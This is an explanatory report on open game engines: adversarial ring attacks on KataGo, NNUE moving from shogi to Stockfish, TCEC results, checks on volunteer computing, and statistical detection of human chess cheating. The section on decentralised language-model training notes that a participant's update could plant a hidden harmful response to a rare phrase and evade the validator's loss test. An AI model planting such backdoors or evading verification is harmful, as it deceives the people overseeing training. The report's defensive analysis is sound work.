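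These win rates depend on how hard the attackers tried as well as on the defence. *Beyond the Board*, FAR AI's account of the work, reports that the ring attack on the December 2023 network won 27% of games when KataGo had 65,536 simulations a move. Wu added positions from that attack and the gift attack to KataGo's training in February 2024. The next adversary won 56% of its games against the stronger May 2024 network with the same amount of search. The attackers had also trained their adversary further, so the higher win rate does not show that Wu's repair made KataGo weaker.

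Nine rounds of training gave KataGo some protection, and the final version lost only a few percent of its games to earlier adversaries. The adversary with the long, thin ring, which used less than 5% of the defender's computing, won 81% of games at 512 simulations but only 4% at 4,096. To a human, all these rings look much the same and are equally hard to defend against. Finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as training KataGo to resist them, so improving this method mainly requires finding attacks with less computing.

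The transformer result counts against Wu's explanation. The engine had learned entirely from its own games, and with 32,768 simulations it was about as strong as a top human player and won two of three games against professionals. It still lost to the ring attack. Even the original adversary, which had never played a transformer, beat it in 2.5% of games. Tseng and colleagues now suspect that self-play causes the flaw. An engine that plays only a copy of itself may rarely build rings or attack them, so training never corrects its poor judgment of them. The researchers acknowledge that a much deeper transformer might not have the flaw.

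Mixed designs have shown some promise. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* alternated transformer layers with convolutional ones. The engine's win rate on the full board against a set of KataGo networks rose from 53.6% to 60.9%, and it handled both ring and ladder positions better. Tseng and colleagues mention a similar hybrid that did better on a set of ring positions but still got some wrong. An engine that does well on a fixed set of positions may still lose to an opponent that trains until it finds the ones the engine misjudges. No published work has yet tested KataGo's 2026 transformers against such an opponent.

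Training engines against varied opponents, instead of only against themselves, might work better. DeepMind did this for the video game StarCraft. It takes more computing power, which a project that depends on a few dozen active volunteers would struggle to supply.

### What open weights contributed

The attackers needed a copy of KataGo that they could run as often as they liked, but they did not need to read its weights. A commercial engine on a home computer would also have let them play unlimited games. Wu probably helped them more by publishing every stage of KataGo's training, which gave them a series of progressively harder opponents. An adversary that starts from scratch learns little from losing every game to a superhuman engine.

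Companies can also look for such flaws in their own engines without publishing anything. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which Timbers and colleagues trained an attacker against a private copy of AlphaZero. The attacker won 90% of games when AlphaZero did not search and 65% when it ran 800 simulations a move. Open weights let people outside the company look for flaws too, and publish the games.

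Professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo every day since 2019, but as far as the researchers know, none of them had exploited either weakness. Finding the weaknesses took a deliberate search, which for the ring attack used more than four times as much computing as Wu's original 19-day run. Once found, the flaw was easy to understand, and anyone could learn to use it from the published games.

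Keeping an engine's weights secret offers little protection against an attack like the ring. Nobody outside Tencent could run FineArt's network freely, but people learned the attack on an open engine, and it worked when they played it by hand against FineArt.

Openness sped up the repair. The researchers gave Wu their game records, and he changed KataGo's training about a month after the paper appeared. Go players online sent in new kinds of ring, and the team that had found the flaw kept testing new networks, so Wu learned that his repairs were incomplete. The owners of closed engines may have fixed theirs too, but outsiders can hardly check.

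The same access helps attackers. Anyone with enough GPUs can train a new adversary against each repaired network Wu publishes, and Tseng and colleagues did so several times with a small fraction of the compute used to train KataGo. People also still use older networks and modified copies. According to KataGo's download page, the network that competitive players improved privately in 2024 may not have the latest fixes for known blind spots. A user who picks it for its strength in ordinary games could get an older version of the flaw.

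## How chess, shogi and Go programmers borrowed from one another

KataGo's strongest networks now come from people who train on data that its volunteers published. Stockfish also builds on other people's work. The neural network it uses to evaluate positions follows a design by Japanese shogi programmers, who had earlier adopted Stockfish's search. The network's training data comes largely from Leela Chess Zero, which reimplemented a method that DeepMind first developed for Go.

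### The evaluation problem in shogi

Shogi players use a 9 × 9 board and may return captured pieces to play as their own, but the game is otherwise close enough to chess that Stockfish's search works well in it. YaneuraOu's *Stockfish NNUE* (2020), an article on the website of a leading shogi engine, acknowledges that shogi programmers had borrowed from Stockfish for about five years and given almost nothing back. They could not borrow Stockfish's evaluation, so they developed their own.

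Most strong shogi engines evaluated positions by adding up machine-learned weights for groups of three pieces, at least one of them a king. The method spread after the source code of the engine Bonanza became public in 2009. It was fast because a move changes only the groups that include the moved piece, so the engine could adjust the old total. But a simple sum cannot account for an arrangement that helps in one situation and is useless in another.

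After AlphaGo's success, several shogi programmers tried convolutional networks, but these needed GPUs. Yu Nasu, a member of a computer shogi club at the company Ziosoft, reported in *EUNN* (2018) that only AlphaZero, on special hardware, had matched the top shogi engines with such a network. He proposed a network, which he called an efficiently updatable neural network (NNUE), that could run on an ordinary processor.

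### Why a move changes so little

The first chess version had 41,024 inputs for each player, according to the Chess Programming Wiki. Each input is 1 when that player's king and one other piece are on particular squares, and 0 otherwise. For example, one of White's inputs is 1 when White's king is on e1 and a white knight is on g1. At most 30 of a player's inputs are 1, because there are at most 30 pieces besides the kings.

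Every input has 256 weights. For each player, the first layer adds up the weights of the inputs that are 1, which gives 256 totals. After a move, the engine can get the new totals from the old ones:

new totals = old totals − weights of inputs that became 0 + weights of inputs that became 1

If White opens by moving a knight from g1 to f3, one input becomes 0 and another becomes 1 for each player. The engine then subtracts 256 numbers and adds 256 for each player, which takes 1,024 operations in total. Recalculating from scratch would take 30 × 256 × 2 = 15,360 operations, or 15 times as many.

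A king move takes more computation because it changes all of that player's inputs, so the engine has to add up the player's totals again. The other player's totals don't depend on where that king stands, so they change only if the king captures something or castles, which also moves a rook.

In the rest of the network, the 512 totals feed 32 values, which feed another 32, which give the final score. The engine has to repeat this part for every position it evaluates, but it takes only 17,440 multiplications. More than 99% of the network's 10.5 million weights are in the first layer, where the shortcut applies. Nasu also stored the weights as small whole numbers, so a modern processor can work on 32 of the smallest at once.

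A GPU can do far more arithmetic than a CPU, but it is efficient only when it handles many positions together. Alpha-beta search is poorly suited to this, because the engine can often skip a position after scoring the one before it. NNUE evaluates positions one at a time with little delay. Nasu chose the layer sizes so that his engine would search about as many positions per second as with the older evaluation.

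His paper included no test results, and he referred readers to the upcoming world shogi championship for evidence of strength. He promised to publish the code, which he had built on YaneuraOu, and hoped that other programmers would find better network designs.

### From shogi to Stockfish

Hisayori Noda, known online as nodchip, led the shogi team that developed NNUE with Nasu. According to the Chess Programming Wiki, Noda first put it into Stockfish in 2019. In January 2020 Larry Kaufman, who worked on the commercial chess engine Komodo, started a TalkChess thread called "The Stockfish of shogi". On 31 May, Henk Drost announced a version of Stockfish with NNUE in that thread.

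That version was still weaker than ordinary Stockfish in June, when YaneuraOu suggested that a few more rounds of training might be enough. On 16 July Drost reported in a new thread that it now "clobbers" Stockfish.

The maintainers merged NNUE on 6 August 2020. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* gives the results of two matches against the hand-written evaluation:

| Threads per engine | Time per game | Games | Won | Lost | Drawn | Elo gain |
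|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 seconds + 0.1 a move | 60,000 | 24,193 | 8,543 | 27,264 | 92.8 |
| 8 | 20 seconds + 0.2 a move | 40,000 | 12,756 | 2,677 | 24,567 | 89.5 |

The margin of error was about 2 Elo in both tests, and the merge was worth roughly 50 ordinary patches. The announcement credited Nasu, Noda, YaneuraOu's author and twelve other contributors. Two volunteers, gekkehenker and sergiovieri, had trained the first networks. Others could train networks and upload them to Fishtest, where the new networks played matches against the current one.

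Later that month the developers gained about 20 more Elo by using the network only when material was fairly even and the faster hand-written evaluation otherwise, according to the Chess Programming Wiki's *Stockfish NNUE*. Stockfish 12, released on 2 September, used both in this way.

According to the Chess Programming Wiki, Nasu then suggested three more techniques from shogi that he thought might add 100 to 200 Elo. One was to use different evaluations in different phases of the game. The network in Stockfish 14, released in July 2021, could specialise by phase, though its developers may have come up with the idea independently.

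### The end of the hand-written evaluation

The Stockfish team stopped developing the old evaluation and kept it for almost three years in case its code proved useful for the network or the search, but it helped with neither. By 2023 the old evaluation still made up about a quarter of Stockfish's code, though the engine used it only when a large material lead had nearly decided the game and speed mattered more than accuracy.

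Next Chess Move's *Remove classical evaluation* reproduces the patch that deleted this code from Stockfish. In three matches of 100,000 games each, the engine lost between 1.7 and 2.4 Elo without it. In normalised Elo, the losses were 3.7 to 4.6 points, well beyond the 1.75-point loss that Fishtest uses today as the lower bound for simplifications. The maintainers accepted the loss so that nobody would have to maintain the code. A clean-up patch, listed in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20230713-0619* (2023), followed by 13 July. Stockfish 16.1, released in February 2024, was the first release without the old evaluation and had a second, smaller network for easily decided positions.

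Some users objected. In a TalkChess thread, *Stockfish removes classical evaluation*, the developer of ShashChess, a Stockfish derivative, complained that the team cared only about playing strength. The old evaluation had about a dozen factors that a human player could understand and switch on or off, whereas the network was a black box. An interactive guide had shown players how much each factor contributed to a position's score. The change hurt people who studied chess this way, but the old code was still under the GPL, and he planned to keep developing his own engine.

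### Training on Leela's judgments

To train the first Stockfish networks, developers had Stockfish search millions of positions to a moderate depth, then adjusted the networks to give similar scores without searching. The networks thus learned some of what a search would have found, which saved the engine part of that work.

Leela Chess Zero was a better source of training data. Its large network judges positions more accurately but is much too slow for a search like Stockfish's. However, it only has to score each training position once, in advance, and a small network can then learn to imitate the scores. Machine learning researchers call this distillation.

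For Stockfish 14, the team combined billions of positions scored by Leela with billions scored by Stockfish, and said that being able to combine the data freely was "essential for the progress made". The network was also larger and better designed, so the data was not the only reason for the progress. Gary Linscott and Tomasz Sobczyk had started a new training program that ran on GPUs and could produce a good network in a couple of hours.

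Faster training let programmers run experiments in less time, and they had many to try. In 2020 YaneuraOu had listed questions that shogi programmers could not yet answer, such as how deeply to search when scoring training positions and what share of those positions should come from openings and endgames.

By version 18, Stockfish could train on more than 100 billion positions scored by Leela. For version 19, the team used hundreds of billions and rescored all of them with a single strong Leela network.

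### Threat inputs and training recipes

The original NNUE inputs encode where the pieces stand but not which pieces attack each other, so the network had to compute the attacks from the combination of inputs. Stockfish 18 added threat inputs, which directly encode which pieces are under attack. These leave a small network less to calculate, but each update takes more computation because moving one piece can begin or end several attacks.

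PlentyChess's author had introduced these inputs to chess engines, and the Stockfish team thanked contributors who had shared their research. Shogi programmers had tried something similar. In 2020, YaneuraOu mentioned that some NNUE variants took account of the squares each piece attacks, and warned that porting the code to Stockfish could be painful. It isn't clear whether the chess programmers knew of this work.

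Training a Stockfish network takes several stages, often with different data and settings. Stockfish 18's developers wrote down each stage's data and settings in standard recipes that a program runs automatically, so other contributors can repeat a run or change one step. Facebook's ELF team, by contrast, could not reproduce the network it had released.

Stockfish 18's gain of up to 46 Elo over Stockfish 17 came from the search as well as the network. One search technique, correction history, adjusts the network's score when earlier parts of the search found that the network misjudges similar positions. Part of the gain had already arrived in version 17.1, which was up to 20 Elo stronger than Stockfish 17.

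The Stockfish 19 network dropped some redundant threat inputs and added inputs for pairs of pawns. Its trainers also accounted for the rounding of weights to small whole numbers during training, instead of rounding only at the end. The team retired the second network because the engine played worse in some of the positions that network had handled.

### Stockfish and Leela in the championship

Stockfish and Leela share data but work very differently. Stockfish runs a small network with alpha-beta search on ordinary processors, while Leela runs a much larger network with Monte Carlo tree search on GPUs and examines far fewer positions. The results of their matches therefore depend partly on the hardware organisers give each side.

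The following results of the 100-game finals of the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC) since 2022 come from Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*:

| Season | Final opponent | Stockfish wins | Opponent's wins | Draws | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 (2022) | Komodo Dragon | 28 | 9 | 63 | 59½–40½ |
| 23 (2022) | Leela | 27 | 10 | 63 | 58½–41½ |
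| 24 (2023) | Leela | 20 | 16 | 64 | 52–48 |
| 25 (2023) | Leela | 27 | 23 | 50 | 52–48 |
| 26 (2024) | Leela | 31 | 17 | 52 | 57–43 |
| 27 (2024–25) | Leela | 35 | 18 | 47 | 58½–41½ |
| 28 (2025) | Leela | 36 | 21 | 43 | 57½–42½ |
| 29 (2026) | Reckless | 41 | 23 | 36 | 59–41 |

The standard error of one final is about three or four points, so the closer results of 2023 could be luck. The combined result of the six finals against Leela is much clearer: Stockfish won 176 games and lost 105, which corresponds to a lead of about 40 Elo. Draws have become less common, presumably because the organisers choose more lopsided openings.

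Leela lost game 43 of the 2025 final when it ran out of time in a drawn position, probably because of a bug, according to My TCEC Experience's *Season 28 superfinal games 91-100, season summary* (2025). Leela won a faster 100-game match without set openings by 50½ to 49½, but Uski pointed out in *Finally LCZero wins Stockfish in 100 games match* that Stockfish had lost a winning position on time. If Stockfish had won that game, it would have won the match by the same score.

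Leela reached the 2025 final only by beating a newer engine, Integral, in the last game of the qualifying division. Leela missed the final the next season. According to Chessdom's *Reckless breaks a duopoly in a historic computer chess shake-up*, Stockfish scored 35 points out of 56, Reckless 34 and Leela 31. Reckless, which Arseniy Surkov wrote with two co-authors, had finished 22nd in its first TCEC event, in spring 2025.

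Blass (2026) noted in *TCEC S29 Superfinal* that Leela had done better in each of its last six finals than Reckless did in its first. Another member had pointed out that Leela scored 50% against Stockfish in the qualifying division, but Blass thought this result came from too few games to be meaningful.

### What openness explains

This improvement in Stockfish depended on other people's published work. Nasu's code was easy to bring back to chess because it was part of an engine that already used Stockfish's search. Stockfish's developers could use Leela's positions without asking a company's permission, and Leela began with code from Stockfish and Leela Zero.

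But closed engines were also competitive. Komodo won three of the first eight TCEC seasons. In the 2022 qualifying division its successor, Komodo Dragon, finished half a point behind Stockfish and three points ahead of Leela, according to Chessdom's *Stockfish wins TCEC Season 22 Premier Division*. Regan (2023), in *Fraught Issues in Statistical Chess Cheating Detection*, listed Stockfish 16 at 3,544, Chess.com's engine Torch at 3,531 and Komodo Dragon at 3,529. Stockfish's lead of 15 rating points over Komodo Dragon means an expected score of only about 52%.

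The closed engines had access to the open projects' ideas, so their results don't show how well a company would do without them. Komodo Dragon was using NNUE soon after Stockfish 12 came out, according to *Evolution of a Chess Fish*, a Chess.com article. The closed engines have since lost ground. Chessdom's *Stockfish wins TCEC Premier Division, the Superfinal starts on Sunday* reports that Komodo Dragon dropped out of the top division for the first time in 2025. Torch first competed in 2026 and scored 27 points in that division, eight fewer than Stockfish.

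Leela's volunteers took their central idea from DeepMind's papers, so openness doesn't explain its origin either. Without those papers, Stockfish would probably still have got NNUE from the shogi programmers, but without an engine as strong as Leela to learn from.

Even a published idea could take years to spread. Nasu described NNUE in April 2018, in Japanese with an English summary, and Stockfish's maintainers merged it more than two years later. Much of that time passed before Noda, who knew the shogi code, made a version that chess programmers could run and test.

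## How projects catch faulty or dishonest contributions

Volunteers' computers play the games used to test Stockfish and train KataGo. Almost anyone can join, and the developers see only what each computer sends back. Repeating every game to check it would take as much computing as the volunteers contributed, so developers look for signs of trouble that take less computing to find.

Honest volunteers can send bad results without knowing it. Their computers may be busy with other work, their graphics cards may produce numerical errors, or they may be running an old version of the program with a known bug. A dishonest volunteer might send bad results on purpose, to help a favourite patch pass or to rank high on the list of contributors with games that took almost no computing.

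A computer's speed matters more in testing than in training. Fishtest games run on a clock, so a computer that slows one engine more than the other skews the result. In self-play for training, the engine searches a set number of positions per move, so a slow computer produces fewer games, but their quality is the same.

### Unequal processor time

In *about wrong results in tests and wrong claims*, Blass suspected a fault because some small changes did so well in part of a Fishtest match. He thought one engine might get 55% of the processor's time for several hundred games in a row. He proposed recording how many positions per second each engine searched and excluding games where the ratio of their speeds was far from normal. He still thought patches that passed both tests were usually good, because such faults would rarely last long enough to decide a test.

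Robert Hyatt, Crafty's author, replied in the same thread that luck makes early results swing widely. He had recently tested a new version of his engine on a laptop. It won about two thirds of the decisive games in the first 200, but after 30,000 games the old version was ahead. Hyatt's example may support Blass instead. With a quarter of the games drawn, the new version led by about 100 wins to 50, a gap that two equal engines would produce only about once in 20,000 matches.

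Blass's filter would have selected games by the engines' speed rather than by who won. Leaving out games because their results looked unlikely would have biased the test towards whatever the developers expected.

### Comparing one worker with the rest

Fishtest's calculations assume that a patch has the same chances of winning, tying or losing a pair of games on every volunteer's computer. To check this, the server calculates a residual for each computer, or worker, which measures how far its results are from the average. According to Stockfish's documentation, Fishtest detects unusual workers with a chi-squared test.

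Suppose that, across all workers, 5% of pairs end with a score of 0 for the patch, 20% with ½, 50% with 1, 20% with 1½ and 5% with 2. One worker has reported 400 pairs:

| Patch's score in the pair | Expected pairs | Reported pairs | (Reported − expected)² / expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| ½ | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| 1 | 200 | 160 | 8 |
| 1½ | 80 | 100 | 5 |
| 2 | 20 | 40 | 20 |

The last column adds up to 33, which is the chi-squared value. The test has four degrees of freedom, because the five counts must add up to 400 and so the first four fix the fifth. An honest worker's value would average about 4 and reach 33 about one time in a million.

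One worker's 400 game pairs make the patch look 26 Elo points stronger, while the average across all workers shows no gain. In a test of 30,000 pairs, those games would raise the measured gain by about 0.35 Elo, which is a lot when a typical patch adds one or two.

Milder deviations are common. An honest worker's residual exceeds 9.5 about 5% of the time, so in a test with 200 workers, about ten would exceed it by chance. Fishtest shows small residuals in green and exceptionally large ones in yellow or red. Stockfish advises volunteers that large residuals may be a cause for concern only if the same worker gets them regularly.

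The test needs many games. If the worker in the example had reported the same percentages from only 40 pairs, chi-squared would be 3.3, a value that honest workers exceed about half the time. A careful cheat could also escape detection. If a volunteer changed eight of 400 pairs from ties to scores of 1½, his results would show a gain of about 3.5 Elo, but chi-squared would be only 1.1. Those 400 pairs would shift a test of 30,000 pairs by just 0.05 Elo, however. To pass a worthless patch this way, he would have to supply a large share of the games, perhaps through many accounts, and his false results would then distort the average that the server uses for comparison.

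An honest contributor's results can differ from others' because of hardware. Some processors have AVX-512 instructions, which speed up neural networks. When Stockfish's developers tested their network-based engine against Stockfish 11, which had no network, the measured gain depended on how many of these processors took part.

On Windows computers with several processors, Stockfish's way of assigning threads to processors interferes with Fishtest, which runs games in parallel. Developers testing patches that run on more than eight threads have to switch off this thread assignment first, or the results will be biased.

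### Accounts, records and upgrades

Training projects keep records that help developers trace bad games. Leela Zero's *leela-zero-server* describes a database that stored each game with the sender's IP address, the program version, the network, the settings and the random seed. The server sent a verification code with each self-play task, and the volunteer's program returned it with the game. The code linked the game to a task but did not prove that the volunteer's computer had played it.

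KataGo requires volunteers to have a verified account and shows their username on each game, so anyone can look through the games of a suspicious account. It also asks people to report odd games. A project can then exclude whoever submitted them. The operator of an older version of the Go server CGOS excluded users by adding their names to a text file called badusers.txt.

Developers also have to stop contributors from running old versions of their program. Leela Zero's server recorded which version played each game but did not use this information when assigning tasks. Leela Chess Zero's *lczero client* includes a script that updates the program automatically. KataGo is stricter and blocked old versions in May 2025 and September 2026.

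Developers could replay a suspicious game using the stored network, settings and seed. The replay might not match exactly, because a search that uses several threads can run differently each time and graphics cards can round numbers differently. But developers could still have the same network search the submitted positions and see whether the moves were plausible. If they checked a random 1% of all games and could recognise any false ones, they would have a 95% chance of catching someone who had sent 300 false games. The documentation for Leela Zero's server does not include a routine of this kind.

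Promotion matches give some protection against bad training data, because a network trained on enough false games should play worse and fail. Leela Zero also required a password to submit a network, so ordinary volunteers could supply only games. But volunteers also played the promotion matches. If one volunteer played 40 of the 400 games and reported them all as wins for a candidate equal in strength to the current network, the candidate's average score would rise from 200 to the 220 it needed, and its chance of passing would rise from 2.6% to about half.

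### KataGo's infinite numbers

None of these checks works well against a fault in the program that everyone runs, because no single volunteer stands out. In 2025 some contributors found that KataGo crashed during self-play on the full board, in positions with an extreme score or komi (the points White gets for moving second). The network's move probabilities had become infinite or "not a number", a computer's result for a calculation with no valid answer.

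To save time, graphics cards often use half precision, a compact format that cannot hold numbers above 65,504. Anything larger counts as infinity, and subtracting infinity from infinity gives "not a number", which spreads through the rest of the calculation. According to KataGo's release notes for version 1.16.1, the likely cause was occasional very large values inside the network. The developers rescaled the weights to shrink those values, and switched part of the calculation to a more precise format one layer earlier.

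In June 2025 the project's website warned contributors that the problem could bias the training data. Each crash discarded a game, which would have done little harm if the crashes were random. But they happened mostly in lopsided positions, so the data would have contained too few of those positions.

### Many bugs, little recorded sabotage

There seems to be no well-documented case of a volunteer deliberately sending false games to Leela Zero, Leela Chess Zero or Fishtest. This may be because volunteers had little to gain, or because any cheating went unnoticed, since mild cheating looks like ordinary noise. The recorded incidents came from the projects' own code and settings.

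The best documented case began in May 2018, when Leela Chess Zero's self-play rating started to fall. In *Lczero stalled in progress?*, Albert Silver (2018) reported a "massive bug" that had also affected training and made the engine "literally refuse to capture a hanging queen". The developers had found that two of the network's inputs were wrong. One counts the moves since the last capture or pawn move, which matters for the fifty-move rule, and the other is 1 on every square. The training program filled in both inputs, but the program that volunteers ran did not, so the network played without information it had learned to use.

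When the developers fixed the bug, the rating jumped once and then kept falling. Leela Chess Zero's *Large Elo fluctuations starting from ID253* (2018) concluded that the bigger problem was overfitting, in which a network memorises its training examples instead of learning general patterns. Volunteers were producing about 160,000 games a day, containing 21.6 million positions. The project was training about six networks a day on 51.2 million positions each, so it used each position about 14 times instead of the ideal of once or slightly less.

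The order of events supports this explanation. The input bug had been in the code for several versions before the rating began to fall, and fixing it did not stop the fall. The rating began to rise as soon as the developers gave the winner prediction less weight in training. They considered discarding recent games and returning to an earlier network, but decided to keep the games and the current network, and to train a new network only after enough new games had arrived.

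A month later, two versions of the rewritten engine, Lc0, sometimes missed checkmates, especially checkmates in one move. In *Something goes wrong with lc0 since yesterday?*, crem (2018) urged everyone to update. Kai Laskos, who had compared engines' moves in the Rybka dispute, supposed that the bug had affected training too.

KataGo's developers found a milder fault in 2021. The program's self-play games had been too similar, especially on small boards, and version 1.8.2 fixed this. The Go player Dave Sigaty then reported on the Life in 19x19 forum that the new version played a third fewer moves per second on his computer. In the same thread, *KataGo Distributed Training and new networks*, Wu traced the slowdown to the program's tuning step, which tries out settings to find the fastest. On some graphics cards, noisy measurements occasionally led it to choose poor settings. Sigaty had rerun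 the tuning by hand, although he didn't need to, and Wu said nobody would have discovered the problem otherwise.

### Checking language-model training

Volunteers who train a language model together send changes to the model's weights rather than games. Each computer calculates its own changes, and the system combines them before training continues. Researchers have shown that dishonest participants can corrupt a shared model through the changes they send.

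Pluralis Research, a company that develops decentralised training, used a gatekeeper called the Authorizer when it trained an 8.6-billion-weight model with volunteers. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, describe four checks on each computer that wants to join:

- It must have enough memory and a fast enough connection.
- It must run an unmodified copy of the software.
- The other computers must be able to reach it.
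- It must identify itself, so that the operator can later bar the computer or its owner.

The Authorizer then issues a signed credential, which the other computers can check without contacting the Authorizer again. The credential expires quickly, so the operator can expel someone by refusing to renew it.

After admission, the operator has much less control. Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot directly confirm that a volunteer's computer is doing its work. They added a program, the Health Monitor, that compares the computers present with the admission records and flags forged progress reports. A computer that fails two out of any three rounds of averaging has to leave. Pluralis also ran the first and last parts of the model and did the averaging on its own machines, mainly for reliability, but this also reduced what a dishonest volunteer could interfere with. Someone who sent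 plausible but wrong numbers on time would still be hard to catch with these checks.

Covenant AI tested contributions directly when it trained Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-weight model. Anyone with suitable hardware could take part, and the project paid participants through a blockchain, a shared public ledger. Payment gives people a reason to cheat that chess and Go volunteers mostly lacked. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a central program called the validator, which applies a participant's update to the model and measures whether the model gets better at predicting a small sample of text. To save time, the validator tests only some participants in each round and keeps a running ranking. It also makes quick checks on everyone, such as whether their copy of the model is up to date.

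The validator also checks for copying. Each participant must train on assigned text, so an honest update should improve the model more on that text than on other text. If an update helps more on the other text, the participant gets a negative score.

The system also scales each update relative to the median size, so that no single participant can dominate the average. Suppose 19 participants each propose raising a weight by 1, and the twentieth proposes lowering it by 100. Averaging these proposals directly would lower the weight by about 4. If the system first shrinks the last proposal to the median size, the average raises the weight by 0.9. Scaling does not help if most participants are dishonest. The loss test would probably miss an update that improves ordinary predictions but plants a harmful response to some rare phrase, because the sample is unlikely to contain that phrase.

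The most thorough check is to repeat the training. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* describes a way to do this for customers who hire someone else to train a model. An auditor who doubts the result trains the model again from the same data, and both sides store fingerprints of the weights along the way. If the final fingerprints differ, they compare the ones halfway through, then halfway through the part that contains the first difference, and so on. For a run of a million steps, about 20 comparisons identify the first step on which they disagree. An honest repeat must give exactly the same numbers, but different graphics cards round differently, so the trainer keeps a log of rounding decisions for the auditor to follow.

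Some methods need less computation because they repeat only part of the work. In Proof-of-Training, for example, checkers rerun the stretches of training in which the weights changed most, assuming that honest training changes them only a little at a time. *Verde* (2025) describes such methods as perhaps suitable only for low-value tasks, because researchers have shown practical ways to fool them. Another option is to give the same job to several providers and investigate any differences in their answers, which multiplies the cost by the number of providers.

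Repeating work takes much less computing for games than for training a large language model. Eight short Fishtest games take one processor core about four minutes, and another volunteer can easily play eight more for comparison. In Covenant-72B, each participant used at least eight data-centre GPUs and trained on about 12 million tokens, or pieces of text, between updates. The validator tests the finished update instead of repeating that work.

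Fishtest's residual, Leela Zero's promotion matches and Covenant-72B's scores all need a central computer to collect the results. Agora's computers can check one another's credentials, but only the Authorizer can issue them. When several providers do the same job, the customer still needs a trusted referee, but the referee recomputes only the disputed step. This works as long as at least one provider is honest.

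## How players who secretly use engines are caught

Stockfish is free, runs on a phone, and is rated about 700 points above the best human players. By the Elo formula, a person that far behind would score about 2 points in 100 games. A player who secretly consults an engine therefore gains a great deal, and doesn't need to do it on every move. *On the Effect of Cheating in Chess* (Keren, 2026) reports that engines given help on only a few well-chosen moves scored much better than equally strong opponents.

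Cheating is easiest online, where nobody sees what else is on the player's desk. Chess.com has about 200 million members and closes about 100,000 accounts a month for breaking its fair play rules, according to Keren. At an in-person tournament, a cheat has to hide a device or get signals from an accomplice, and officials can look for both. In 2019 the grandmaster Igors Rausis admitted using a phone during a game in Strasbourg, and FIDE banned him for six years and took away his title. When officials find no phone and the player admits nothing, the main evidence is the player's moves.

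### A model of how people choose moves

FIDE relies on a method by Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo and a strong chess player. The method estimates how often a player of a given rating would find each move, and compares this estimate with the moves the player made.

An engine first scores every reasonable move in each position. Regan's model uses only these scores and doesn't know where the pieces stand. Regan (2024), in *Cheating Detection and Cognitive Modeling at Chess*, gives the formula that turns scores into probabilities. If the best move has probability p, a move that is δ pawns worse has probability

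p^(e^((δ/s)^c))

The value of p follows from the rule that all the probabilities add up to 1. The other two numbers describe the player. A low s (sensitivity) means that the player notices small differences between moves, and a high c (consistency) means that the player rarely makes big mistakes. Here is an example with three possible moves and invented values of s and c:

| Move | Pawns lost | Stronger player (s = 0.1, c = 0.5) | Weaker player (s = 0.3, c = 0.4) |
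|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0 | 67% | 58% |
| Slightly worse | 0.1 | 33% | 36% |
| Blunder | 1 | 0.01% | 6% |

Regan fitted the values for each rating level to in-person games from 2010 to 2019. The current model also uses how a move's score changes as the engine looks deeper, because people fall for moves that look good at first. In about 15% of positions, it predicts that the player will choose an inferior move.

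Adding up the probabilities gives the number of times the player should agree with the engine. The z-score measures how far the actual number is from that:

z = (actual matches − expected matches) / standard deviation

A player rated about 2,100 agrees with Stockfish 16 on about half of all moves, according to Regan's *Arbiters Corner April 2025*. Agreement rises only from 39% at a rating of 1,400 to 61% at 2,800. Suppose a 2,100 player makes 200 moves in a nine-game tournament, not counting standard opening moves, and matches the engine on 130 of them. If every move had an even chance of matching, the expected number would be 100 and the standard deviation √(200 × ½ × ½) = 7.1, so 130 matches would be 4.2 standard deviations above the expected number (z = 4.2). Regan then lowers z by 10–15%, to about 3.7, because consecutive moves often belong to one plan and are not independent.

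He calculates two more z-scores, one that counts any equally good move as a match and one for the average loss per move, and combines all three. To check the calibration, he ran millions of trials on random samples of real games and adjusted the scores until they followed a normal distribution.

Regan can also run the model in reverse, finding the s and c that best fit a player's moves and converting them into an "intrinsic" rating, which depends on the quality of the moves, not the results. These ratings are imprecise. When Anatoly Karpov and Mikhail Tal tied for first place in Montreal in 1979, after 18 games each, Karpov's intrinsic rating was 2,625, give or take 155, and Tal's was 2,730, give or take 185. Karpov's official rating was 2,705 and Tal's was 2,615.

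The full analysis takes hours per game, so arbiters can start with a quick screening that compares each player with the average for their rating. The screening often flags players whose positions had obvious best moves. The full analysis accounts for this, and these players' scores frequently return to the normal range.

### One in a thousand happens every week

In December 2012 Borislav Ivanov, a Bulgarian rated 2,227, played like a strong grandmaster at a tournament in Zadar, Croatia. Officials searched him and found nothing. Regan analysed his games with Rybka 3 and Houdini 3, two engines from the licence disputes. Nearly 70% of Ivanov's moves matched the engine's, and his intrinsic rating was between 3,089 and 3,258. The highest official rating any player had reached at the time was Magnus Carlsen's 2,861.

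A good result alone does not produce such figures. Alan Tate, a Scottish master, had a similarly surprising tournament in 2010, but he matched the engine on only 51% of his moves, less often than the opponents he beat did.

Ivanov's case made Regan ask when statistics could be enough on their own. In *The Crown Game Affair*, Regan (2013) pointed to *The Week in Chess*, a free weekly collection of tournament games, whose current issue had games by 1,010 players. Even if all of them were honest, one should show a deviation with odds of 1,000 to 1 against it by chance, and the probability of at least one such player is about 64%. Spectators would probably suspect that player, because playing like an engine also tends to win games.

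Regan therefore ignored results of this size unless there was also evidence against the player unrelated to the quality of the moves. In *Littlewood's Law* (Regan, 2013), he suggested measuring odds in weeks of chess, assuming 1,000 performances a week. A z-score of 3.1 occurs by chance about once a week, 4 about once in seven months, 4.75 once in 20 years and 5 once in 60 years. He proposed 5 as the level at which statistics could stand alone as evidence.

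The meaning of a z-score also depends on how common cheating is. Regan (2022), in *Statistical Chess Cheating Detection*, estimates that one player in 5,000 to 10,000 cheats in person, and one in 50 to 100 online. The following table assumes one in 10,000 in person and one in 100 online, and that every cheat reaches the score shown:

| z-score | Honest players who reach it | Cheats per honest player, in person | Cheats per honest player, online |
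|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 1 in 161 | 0.02 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 1 in 741 | 0.07 | 7 |
| 4 | 1 in 31,574 | 3 | 320 |
| 4.25 | 1 in 94,000 | 9 | 940 |
| 5 | 1 in 3.5 million | 350 | 35,000 |

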